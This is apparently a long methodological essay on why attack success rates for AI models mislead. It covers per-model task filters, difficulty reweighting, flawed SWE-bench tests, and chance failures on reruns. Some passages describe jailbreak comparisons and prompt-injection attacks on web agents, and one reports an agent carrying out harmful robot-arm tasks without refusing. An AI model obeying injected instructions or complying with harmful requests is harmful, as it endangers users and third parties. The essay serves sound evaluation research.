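If each model is attacked only on the inputs it gets right, the models are tested on different sets of inputs. The more accurate model's set tends to include harder inputs that the less accurate model gets wrong, and attacks tend to succeed more often on those. The more accurate model can therefore have a higher attack success rate even if it resists the attack better on both easy and hard inputs.

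### A weaker model that looks more robust

Suppose a researcher attacks two code models on 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, with these results:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved before the attack | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, broken by the attack | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Hard tasks solved before the attack | 40 | 5 |
| Of those, broken by the attack | 24 (60%) | 4 (80%) |
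| Attack success rate | 29 of 90 (32%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |

The attack breaks a larger share of the weak model's right answers than of the other model's at both levels of difficulty, yet the weak model has the lower overall attack success rate.

This happens because each rate averages over a different mix of tasks. Hard tasks make up 44% of the strong model's eligible tasks but only 9% of the weak model's:

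strong: (50/90) × 10% + (40/90) × 60% = 32%

weak: (50/55) × 20% + (5/55) × 80% = 25%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The ranking of models A and B reversed earlier because the success rate ignores how many answers a model gets right before the attack. In this example, the success rate is also misleading about how well those right answers withstand attack.

The mix of easy and hard tasks each model solves matters only if the attack breaks hard tasks more often than easy ones. If it broke 10% of the strong model's right answers on both easy and hard tasks, and 20% of the weak model's, the success rates would be 10% and 20% regardless of the mix.

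### Do attacks break harder inputs more often?

In image research, the choice of inputs seems to affect how often attacks succeed. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) altered photographs to fool one classifier and counted how often the altered versions also fooled others. They used seven classifiers and only photographs that all seven got right. For each photograph, they divided the classifier's second-highest probability by its highest to measure how close the second-choice label came to the first.

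Photographs whose second-choice class scored close to the first fooled more classifiers and needed smaller changes. For an attack that repeats small steps of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used, the closeness of the second choice had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of classifiers fooled and −0.64 with the size of the change needed. An input that a model only just gets right is still eligible for the test, but an attacker needs only a small change to make the model get it wrong.

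Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found a related pattern in language models. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered every question under 24 conditions, which varied factors such as the wording, the worked examples in the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed.

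A model's score on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variance in its robustness on that dataset. Each extra point of performance went with about 1.05 extra points of robustness. On the film reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97%, and gave the same answer under all 24 conditions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If the mistakes had fallen at random, that share would have been 33% to 54%, so the mistakes cluster on a few difficult reviews, and most reviews are easy under every condition.

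This supports the idea that difficulty drives much of what robustness tests measure, but the study used harmless variations rather than attacks, and it counts a model as robust even if it gives the same wrong answer 24 times. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, since robustness should improve along with performance. That doesn't follow when an attacker searches for the worst change, a case they leave to future work. For example, the highly accurate image classifier from Salvatore and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0%.

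Even when the changes to inputs are harmless, robustness depends on more than difficulty. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger was robust on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%.

If attacks break harder inputs more often, the filter tends to make the more accurate of two models look less robust than it is. So if the attack success rate is still lower for the more accurate model, that model is probably more robust. In the XOXO results on HumanEval+, the attack broke about 72 of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's 143 correct programs and 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's 83. Even if Qwen also solved all 83 of Llama's tasks, and all 72 of its broken programs were among them, the attack's success rate against Qwen on those tasks would be 87% (calculated here), still lower than against Llama.

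A comparison is doubtful when the more accurate model also has the higher attack success rate. This happened with StarCoder and CodeLlama when Han and colleagues defended both with ENBECOME.

### Attacking only what every model gets right

Researchers can put models on the same footing by attacking only the shared inputs, by reweighting the results, or by counting every input. All three put the strong model ahead in the example:

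| Measure | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each model's own eligible tasks | 32% | 25% |
| Success rate on tasks both models solve | 15% | 25% |
| Success rate reweighted to half easy, half hard | 35% | 50% |
| Failure rate under attack, all 100 tasks | 39% | 59% |

Suppose the strong model solves all 55 tasks that the weak model solves, and the attack breaks the five shared hard tasks at the same 60% rate as the strong model's other hard tasks. The attack then succeeds on 8 of the 55 tasks against the strong model and 14 against the weak one. The 60% is a guess, since the five hard tasks that even the weak model solves may be easier than the rest. But even if the attack broke all five, it would succeed on only 10 of the 55 tasks (18%) against the strong model, still fewer than the 14 against the weak one.

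The drawback is that the shared tasks are mostly easy. Half of the original tasks were hard, but only 5 of the 55 shared tasks are. The comparison leaves out 35 hard tasks that the strong model solved, along with 21 of the attack's 29 successes against it.

The shared set also depends on which other models are in the study. If the researcher adds a third model that solves 30 easy tasks and no hard ones, only those 30 remain in the set. The attack's success rate against the strong model then falls from 15% to about 10%, though neither the model nor the attack has changed.

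Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, used both separate and shared sets. They compared 18 image classifiers using 1,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In their main experiments, they attacked each classifier only on the photographs it got right. The classifiers' published accuracies ran from 41.5% to 82.7%, so these sets would have ranged from about 415 to about 827 photographs (calculated here).

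The strongest attacks succeeded on almost every eligible photograph, so Su and colleagues mainly compared how large a change each classifier withstood. Among the classifiers with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, they found that

size of change needed = a + b × ln(classification error)

where a and b are fitted constants and b is positive. More accurate classifiers therefore gave way to smaller changes. Separate eligible sets could produce such a trend by themselves, because a more accurate classifier's average includes harder photographs, which need smaller changes.

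Su and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 327 photographs that all 18 classifiers got right, and the trend held. For an attack that looks for the smallest total change, b was about a fifth lower than in the main experiment (calculated here). The difference in photographs seems to explain only a small part of the result, at least for photographs that even the weakest classifier got right.

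### How transfer studies choose their images

Studies of transfer attacks, like the one by Ozbulak and colleagues, often use the same set of inputs for every model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) used 100 photographs that all five of its classifiers got right. The paper explains that transfer between two models means less if they can't classify the original photograph. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used a new random set of 5,000 photographs for each experiment, all of which every classifier in that experiment got right.

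Ozbulak and colleagues used every photograph that all seven of their classifiers got right, which came to 19,025, or about 38% of the ImageNet validation set. They acknowledge that this removes photographs that are hard for at least one classifier and call the result a "best-case analysis".

They then tested how much the choice of photographs matters within a shared set. They drew 1,000 of the 19,025 photographs at random, the most common sample size in earlier studies, and repeated this 10,000 times. With the classifiers and attacks unchanged, the highest and lowest transfer rates across draws differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The average draw closely matched the full set, but two papers that each drew their own sample could reach conflicting results by chance.

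*RobustBlack* avoids this by attacking every classifier on the same 5,000 photographs, which RobustBench lists by identifier. Adding a classifier doesn't change the set, and other researchers can use it. However, the set includes photographs that some of the classifiers get wrong before any attack.

A transfer study could also use a separate set of photographs for each pair of models, since only those two need to get the originals right. Adding another model would then not change the existing results, but results for different pairs would be based on different sets of photographs.

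### Reweighting by difficulty

A researcher can instead keep each model's own eligible inputs but give every model the same mix of difficulty when averaging. If w is the weight given to hard tasks, the adjusted rate is

(1 − w) × success rate on easy tasks + w × success rate on hard tasks

With w at 50%, as in the original 100 tasks, the strong model's rate is 35% and the weak model's is 50%. Attacking only shared tasks amounts to setting w at 9%, because 5 of the 55 shared tasks are hard. Reweighting lets the researcher choose w and keep it the same when another model is added to the study.

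Comparing the models this way requires a measure of difficulty that is the same for every model. A model's own confidence is unsuitable, because a task on which the strong model has low confidence may be one the weak model can't solve at all. The person who wrote the tasks could label their difficulty, or the researcher could count how many models outside the comparison solve each one.

An imperfect measure corrects only part of the problem. Ozbulak and colleagues found that leaving out photographs with very close or very distant runners-up cut the largest difference between random draws from 12.5 points to 7.6. The measure worked better for identifying photographs that are easy to attack than those that are hard to attack. In the example, too, the 40 hard tasks that the strong model solves may be harder on average than the weak model's five, even though all of them are labeled "hard".

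Finer levels of difficulty would help, but each would contain fewer tasks. The weak model's 80% on hard tasks already comes from only five tasks. If the attack had broken three of them instead of four, the reweighted rate would be 40%, not 50%. If a model solves nothing at some level, it has no attack success rate there to reweight.

### Counting every input

Robust accuracy is measured on all inputs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a subset. Of the 100 tasks, the strong model solves 61 both before and under attack, and the weak model solves 41. The researcher also doesn't need a measure of difficulty, and adding other models to the study doesn't change the result.

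However, this 20-point lead mixes clean accuracy with resistance to attack. If the weak model solved as many tasks as the strong one before the attack, but the attack still broke 20% of its easy tasks and 80% of its hard ones, its robust accuracy would rise from 41% to 48%. Clean accuracy would then account for 7 points of the gap and resistance for the other 13. If the weak model instead gained the strong model's resistance but kept its own clean accuracy, its robust accuracy would rise to 47%, so resistance would account for 6 points and clean accuracy for 14. Both calculations are valid, so there is no single way to divide the gap between clean accuracy and resistance.

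People need that division when they are testing whether a training method makes a model harder to attack, but not when they are choosing a model to use. For such a test, attack success rates at each level of difficulty are more informative than either overall figure.

### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a medical trial. Behind it stands the quantity that the researcher wants to know, which is how likely the attack is to succeed on inputs of a given kind, under given conditions and by a given standard. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

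- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Three-year survival under an old treatment and two-year survival under a new one are not, however many patients are in the trial.
- **Measurement validity:** each success rate must accurately measure its underlying quantity.

Their main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting the language model Llama 2 13B Chat to answer harmful requests. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds a string of characters to the request. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while GCG had only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is

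1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with its output set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

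A comparison can be coherent and still fail on validity if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, the true attack success rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second (calculated here). The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

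Some inputs can also be invalid because the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues tested models on 160 requests labelled harmful, and the models answered between 31% and 52% of them before any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A study that dropped every request a model already answered would remove many of the harmless ones, but it would drop different requests for each model.

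Chouldechova and colleagues don't discuss testing only on inputs a model gets right, but their first condition applies to that practice. In the easy-and-hard example, the strong model's 32% and the weak model's 25% come from different populations of tasks. The figures can support the claim that the attack overturns a larger share of the strong model's right answers, but not that the strong model is easier to attack on the same tasks, which is how readers are likely to understand them.

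### When papers use different subsets

The inputs can differ between papers as well as between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on safety tests for language models, cites studies that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger datasets. Researchers usually did this to save computing time, concentrate on harder prompts or remove poor ones. Many gave little or no explanation of which prompts they chose or why.

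Beyer and colleagues argue that testing on a new selection of inputs saves less computing than it seems to. It reduces the computing needed for a single paper, but a fair comparison with that paper requires rerunning the older attacks and defences on the new selection. They recommend using the full dataset or, if that takes too much computing, a small subset that the dataset's creators fix in advance.

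They also give reasons to use small sets. Attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so a small set lets researchers with limited budgets test ideas quickly. If an attack's effect is large, 50 prompts may be enough to show it. They also cite work in which 100 carefully chosen questions reliably approximated models' scores on a test of more than 15,000.

Using a fixed subset of inputs makes papers easier to compare, but models can still have different eligible inputs within it, as Llama and Qwen did in the XOXO experiments.

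### Agents that can't finish the attacker's task

Low ability can also make an AI agent look safe. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Evtimov and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that use websites. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often couldn't complete what the attacker wanted, which the researchers called "security by incompetence".

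One remedy is to count an attack as successful as soon as it diverts the agent, whether or not the agent goes on to achieve the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this in its tests on WASP.

Another option is to record refusals and failed attempts separately. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) does this for agents that control a robot arm, using 36 tasks that lead to harm through a user's mistake, a user's malice or a hidden instruction. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra caused the harm in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high. It never refused at either setting, so the other 28% at low effort were failed attempts. The benchmark is small, but it shows how a more capable setting can raise the attack success rate without lowering the refusal rate.

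A spending limit can also lower a model's attack success rate by cutting its runs short. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models working as agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, for this reason. The benchmark also measures how many ordinary tasks each agent completes without an attack, which helps to rule out incompetence as the explanation for a low rate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both completed 92.5% of these tasks, but the attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4.

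## What happens when the test suite passes wrong code or fails right code?

A test suite gives a false pass when a wrong program passes every test, usually because no test covers the inputs it mishandles. It gives a false failure when a correct program fails a test because the test is broken or checks for something the task doesn't require. Either error can make the reported attack success rate too high or too low.

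### Thin tests

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 80 pass the tests, but 10 of those 80 are wrong. An attack breaks 30 of the 70 correct programs, and 25 of those 30 fail the tests. The model also rewrites the 10 wrong programs under attack, and 4 of the new versions fail a test.

| Before the attack | Programs | Fail a test under attack | Really broken by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and passes | 70 | 25 | 30 |
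| Wrong, but passes | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| All eligible | 80 | 29 | 30 |

The study reports a success rate of 29 of 80, or 36%. The true rate is 30 of 70, or 43%.

If all 10 wrong programs fail under attack instead of 4, the reported rate becomes 35 of 80, or 44%, which is slightly too high instead of too low. This could easily happen, because a program that passed by luck may not pass again.

A weaker attack can also reverse the direction of the error. If the attack breaks only 6 of the 70 right programs, the true success rate is 9%. If the tests catch 5 of those 6 and the same 4 wrong programs fail, the reported rate is 9 of 80, or 11%.

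In general, let q be the share of eligible programs that are false passes, d the share of real breaks that the tests catch, and f the share of false passes that fail under attack. If s is the true success rate, then

reported rate = (1 − q)sd + qf

In the example, q is 12.5%, d is 83% and f is 40%. An attack that broke nothing would have a reported success rate of 5% if 4 of the 10 wrong programs failed. The reported gap between two attacks would also be 73% of its true size. Thin tests can therefore make strong attacks look weaker and weak attacks look stronger.

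### Over-strict tests

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports for testing coding agents, is to fix a date field in the web framework Django that crashes when someone submits a very large year. According to the bug report, the field only needs to stop crashing, but the test requires it to return exactly the string "0-0-0". *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a fix fails the test if it stops the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

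If a model writes a correct fix before the attack but the test suite fails it, the task is ineligible. Excluding these tasks biases the attack success rate only if the attack would have succeeded on them more or less often than on the rest.

The other possibility is worse. The model may return "0-0-0" before the attack and the submitted values afterwards. Both programs are right, but the study records a successful attack. Suppose an attack really breaks 20% of the eligible programs, and for a tenth of the others the model switches to a correct answer that the tests reject. The reported rate is then

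20% + 80% × 10% = 28%

Attacks that search for a successful edit make this problem worse. The search stops and records a success as soon as the tests reject a program, even if the program is correct. When the tests pass wrong code, the search continues and may find another failure that they catch. A longer search therefore has more chances both to make up for a false pass and to run into a false failure.

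### How many wrong programs do thin tests let through?

Researchers began adding tests to the standard programming tasks on a large scale with EvalPlus, introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). EvalPlus generates new inputs by asking a language model for them and by automatically altering existing ones. The plus signs in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the task sets that Štorek and colleagues attacked, refer to these extra tests. According to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 10 to 784 on HumanEval and from 3 to 105 on MBPP. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the extra HumanEval tests lowered pass rates by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

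*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* extended these tests to Java, C++ and JavaScript, raising the number of tests per task from about 7 in HumanEval-X, the multi-language version of HumanEval, to more than 700. In one example, the model CodeGen-6B had to write a Java function that returns the distinct numbers in a list in ascending order. It put the numbers into a `HashSet`, which removes duplicates but doesn't sort. The numbers in the original test happened to come out in order, so the program passed. Given a list of negative numbers, the program returned them in descending order, from −1 to −6.

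The researchers also had to change between 30 and 50 of the 164 reference solutions in each language, because the originals mishandled unusual inputs or ran too slowly.

They also measured Robust Drop under both sets of tests. They describe the drop as roughly the same under both, but individual results moved a long way in each direction:

| Model, language and edit | Robust Drop, HumanEval-X tests | Robust Drop, EvalPlus tests |
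|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, C++, task description | 43% | 57% |
| InCoder-1B, JavaScript, function name | 49% | 29% |

These models solved only about 7% to 12% of the tasks, so a few programs can move the result this far. Something besides the tests may also have changed. InCoder's share of tasks solved in every altered version rose from 4% to 5% under the EvalPlus tests, which can't happen if researchers only add tests and run the same programs. For the two strongest models, Magicoder and QwenCode, all 12 original pass rates fell by exactly two percentage points, which is oddly uniform across separate models and languages.

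### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench and its successors give an agent a software project and a description of a problem, then run hidden tests on the agent's code change, called a patch. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own patch, so the tests can easily miss errors in a different patch or reject one that works.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for false passes. The researchers used a language model to write tests for untested code near each fix. They then had it write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and all 30 agents changed rank.

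Some of the new tests were too strict at first. Yu and colleagues found by hand that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' fix, and corrected them. Even with those tasks excluded, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15% (calculated here).

When a patch fails a new test, it isn't always clear whether the patch is wrong or the test is too strict. In Yu and colleagues' main example, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches work when the password is text but fail when it is stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numbers, so a developer could reasonably call the new test too strict.

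*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives an even higher figure. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model then searched for any input on which the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Counting those patches as failures lowered the pass rate to 58.2%, which overturned about 32% of the passes (calculated here). But a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 sources, recommends treating such a difference as a reason to look closer and keeping a separate label for uncertain cases.

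Other audits looked mainly for false failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. The sample was drawn from the hardest tasks, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the full benchmark (calculated here). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task description, so a working fix without a function of that name fails immediately.

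OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Months later, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. The causes include tests that are too strict and tests that accept incomplete fixes.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for over-strict tests, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. For the flagged Verified tasks, they had a model loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix, and 61% passed. Some of those patches are surely wrong, since looser tests also accept more bad code. When the researchers required the model to loosen tests that neither of the first two models had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

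If all the newly passing patches are correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found an average loss of 14.6 points for the 30 agents they tested. The two corrections might partly cancel in an agent's overall score, but not in the set of eligible tasks, because one adds tasks with correct patches and the other removes tasks with wrong ones.

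The company Datacurve checked 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks for both errors, using a language model as judge. ProPakistani (2026) reports that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. These figures are consistent only if 8.5% and 24% are shares of all the solutions reviewed, not of the wrong and right solutions separately. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it published the audit alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

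These audits show how uncertain an attack success rate can be, although none of them measured an attack. Suppose a study reports 50%, a fifth of its eligible patches are wrong but passed the tests, and the tests catch every real break. The success rate on the correct patches could be anywhere from 37.5%, if every wrong patch fails the tests under attack, to 62.5%, if none does (calculated here).

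Keeping only tasks the agent passes removes many tasks with over-strict tests. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others, so flagged tasks would make up about 10% of a typical agent's eligible set (calculated here). But the flagged tasks that remain may be especially easy to "break". An agent that passes one has guessed a detail the task doesn't state, worked it out from the project, or remembered it from training. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 recalling a parameter name that one task's tests required but its description didn't mention. If an attacker's edit stops the agent from recalling such a detail, the agent may write an equally good fix and still fail the tests.

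### A defence that looked robust because its code didn't work

A static analyser can be an extreme case of a thin test because it never runs the code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) attacks three methods meant to make language models write safer code. One of them, PromSec, repairs insecure programs by asking a model for new versions until an analyser finds no more weaknesses or the attempts run out.

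The researchers first scored PromSec with the analyser Bandit, as its developers had. Without an attack, 88% of PromSec's programs counted as secure. The researchers then tried nine attacks, such as adding useless code or comments that recommend unsafe practices. The score rose under all nine, to between 90% and 98%.

Tessa and colleagues then switched to tasks with tests that check both whether the code works and whether it is secure. One attack reversed the security advice in comments, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Another reworded instructions as a beginner's questions.

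| Attack on PromSec | Secure by CodeQL | Secure by Bandit | Doesn't work | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| Reversed advice | 99.4% | 77.8% | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| Beginner's questions | 99.6% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 4.8% |

CodeQL, another analyser, showed no harmful effect from the attacks. The tests showed that at least 77% of the programs that had been working and secure were no longer both after reversed advice, and at least 64% after the beginner's questions (calculated here). If a study had used CodeQL to choose its eligible programs, at least 86% of them would have been false passes (calculated here).

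PromSec's broken programs look secure because code that does very little has few dangerous patterns. In one task, PromSec's code treated a web request as the wrong type of object and crashed when it tried to read the data. Both analysers and a language model judge rated the program secure. In another task, the failure was less complete. PromSec generated an encryption key correctly but didn't put the code in the function that the tests call.

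Tessa and colleagues also report a "consensus" rate, the share of programs that pass the tests, both analysers and the language model. For PromSec without an attack, this rate is 15.5%, but only 13.3% of programs pass the tests. The consensus rate cannot be the higher of the two if it requires passing the tests, so the test results are safer to use.

### Tests that change their verdict

Some tests can pass on one run and fail on another, even when the program is the same. A test with a time limit may fail on a busy computer, and one that depends on random numbers or the current date may fail only occasionally. OpenAI notes that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python.

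Even rare false failures matter when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose every program the model writes is right, but the tests wrongly fail 1% of runs at random. An attack that stops at the first failure and tries 100 edits has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of "succeeding" on each task. A hundred edits is realistic for attacks like those of Štorek and colleagues. This problem is separate from randomness in the model's own answers, and setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't fix it.

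If a success counts only when the same program fails three runs in a row, the chance of a false success over 100 edits falls to about 0.01% (calculated here), provided the failures are independent. A test that fails because the Python version is wrong will fail every time, so researchers should also check that the reference solution passes on the same computer.

Researchers can remove some causes of these errors. Tessa and colleagues replaced unpredictable inputs with fixed ones and gave every program the same time limits. Aggarwal and Hu reran the original tests on failed patches. If they couldn't reproduce a patch's failure, they didn't count it as a patch that passed because of their looser tests. Wu and colleagues recommend recording time-outs, skipped tests and repeated runs, so that readers can tell a wrong answer from a run that never finished.

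### Correcting the reported rate

Adding tests is the obvious remedy for false passes, and the simplest source is the project's own test suite. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores were inflated because SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their fix. Researchers need to review the other files before adding them, because some check only coding style. Any new test should also accept several different correct solutions, because a test that accepts only the reference solution may reject other correct code.

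A stronger test suite has to be run on the programs written before the attack as well as those written under it. In the example with 80 eligible programs, suppose a researcher applies perfect tests only to the programs written under attack, and the 10 that were wrong from the start are still wrong. The researcher would count 40 failures among 80, a rate of 50%. Applying the tests to both sets excludes those 10, which leaves 30 failures among 70, the true rate of 43%.

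If an attack works by searching, the researcher has to rerun it with better tests, because rescoring the saved programs isn't enough. The original search stopped when the old tests reported a failure, and with better tests it might have continued and found a real failure.

Dropping tasks with poor tests is another option. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the tests in SWE-bench Pro, checked its judgements by hand, and kept 461 of the 731 tasks. This removes both kinds of error but adds a second filter to the one that discards tasks the model gets wrong.

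When better tests are impractical, people can check a sample of programs by hand. The sample needs to include programs that passed under attack as well as the reported successes. In the example, checking only the reported successes makes the estimate worse. A reviewer who compared both versions of those 29 programs would rule out the 4 that were wrong from the start, leaving 25 of 80, or 31%. That is further from the true 43% than the original 36%, because the reviewer never sees the 5 real breaks that the tests missed.

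In its check of SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review only patches that had passed the tests. It assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed, and called this assumption fairly reasonable. Later results from Aggarwal and Hu suggest that many failed patches were right. METR could have tested its assumption by having the maintainers also review a small random sample of failed patches.

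## How much of a measured success rate could be chance?

Even if the tests grade every answer correctly, a study that keeps every task a language model passed once will include some that the model passed by luck. The model will fail some of those on a later attempt even if the attack has no effect, and the study will count those failures as successful attacks.

### Failures without an attack

Let p be the probability that the model passes a particular task on any one run, and let E[p] be the average of p over all tasks. One run then makes a share E[p] of the tasks eligible. The model passes a task twice in a row with probability p², so a share E[p²] of all tasks pass both the first run and a rerun. Among the eligible tasks, the share that fail the rerun is

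chance success rate = 1 − E[p²]/E[p]

Suppose a model always passes 50 of 100 tasks and passes each of the other 50 half the time. On average, 75 tasks pass the first run: the 50 reliable ones and 25 of the others. If a researcher reruns those 75 with the same prompts, the model fails an average of 12.5 of them. An attack that did nothing would therefore have a success rate of 16.7%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme result the next time, because the luck that helped get them selected doesn't carry over. Here, all the eligible tasks passed the first run, but their average probability of passing is only 83.3%.

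Since E[p²] equals E[p]² plus the variance of p, and E[p] is the clean accuracy a, the formula can also be written as

chance success rate = 1 − a − Var(p)/a

The rate of chance failures is zero if the model either always passes or always fails each task. It is highest, at 1 − a, if the model has the same probability p of passing every task, where a is its clean accuracy. A single rerun can therefore turn at most 13% of right answers wrong for a model with 87% clean accuracy, but up to 56% for a model with 44%.

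### How much do identical runs differ?

Test results can vary very little between runs when the model gives a single answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) studied how small slips in a prompt affect the security of generated code in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. Before altering the prompts, they had three models answer each of 108 CWEval prompts three times at temperature 0. The test results varied for only 2 of the 324 model-prompt pairs, which they attribute to rounding differences in GPU arithmetic.

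Agents vary much more, because they take many steps and react to what happens along the way. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested a way of giving feedback to agents that build websites. The agents got feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the researchers measured random variation by comparing first attempts between a run with feedback and a run without it. With the model MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 did. Based on the logs, these differences appeared to have causes outside the model, such as a web server taking longer to start in one run.

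If such changes go equally in both directions, an agent that solves 40% of its tasks would fail about 14% of the eligible ones on a rerun (calculated here). But the WatchPoint tasks build on one another, so an early failure can cause later ones and inflate the count. The two runs also differed slightly, because feedback on one task can affect the code the agent starts from on the next. Results still changed a great deal on some projects where the researchers had switched the feedback off, including one that went from half its tasks solved to none.

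In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Results on individual tasks vary more than the average does, because gains and losses largely cancel. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means that about 11% of all tasks pass on one run and fail on the next. For an agent that solves 60% of the tasks, about 19% of its successes would fail on a rerun (both percentages calculated here).

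*AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. If a researcher had selected the scenarios the agent passed in one run, then used another run to test an attack that did nothing, the attack's measured success rate would have averaged between 12% and 22%, depending on how often the agent passed the 16 unstable scenarios (calculated here).

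Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and suggest reporting pass^k, the probability that an agent passes the same task k times in a row. This is useful for attack studies too, because pass^2 equals E[p²], and a reader who knows pass^2 and pass@1 can calculate the chance success rate for a single rerun. If a model passes c of n runs of a task, c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)) estimates p² for that task.

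### Many tries at the same task

An attack that searches for a successful edit needs only one failure. With k tries, the chance success rate becomes

1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹]/E[p]

In the example with 100 tasks, the rate rises from 16.7% after one try to 29.2% after three. With more tries it approaches 33.3%, because the model eventually fails all 25 of the eligible tasks that it passes only half the time, but never fails the other 50.

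Tasks that the model almost always passes are a bigger problem because they look reliable in a few reruns. The table shows how likely a model is to fail an unchanged task at least once.

| Probability of passing one run | 1 try | 10 tries | 70 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 97% | almost 100% |
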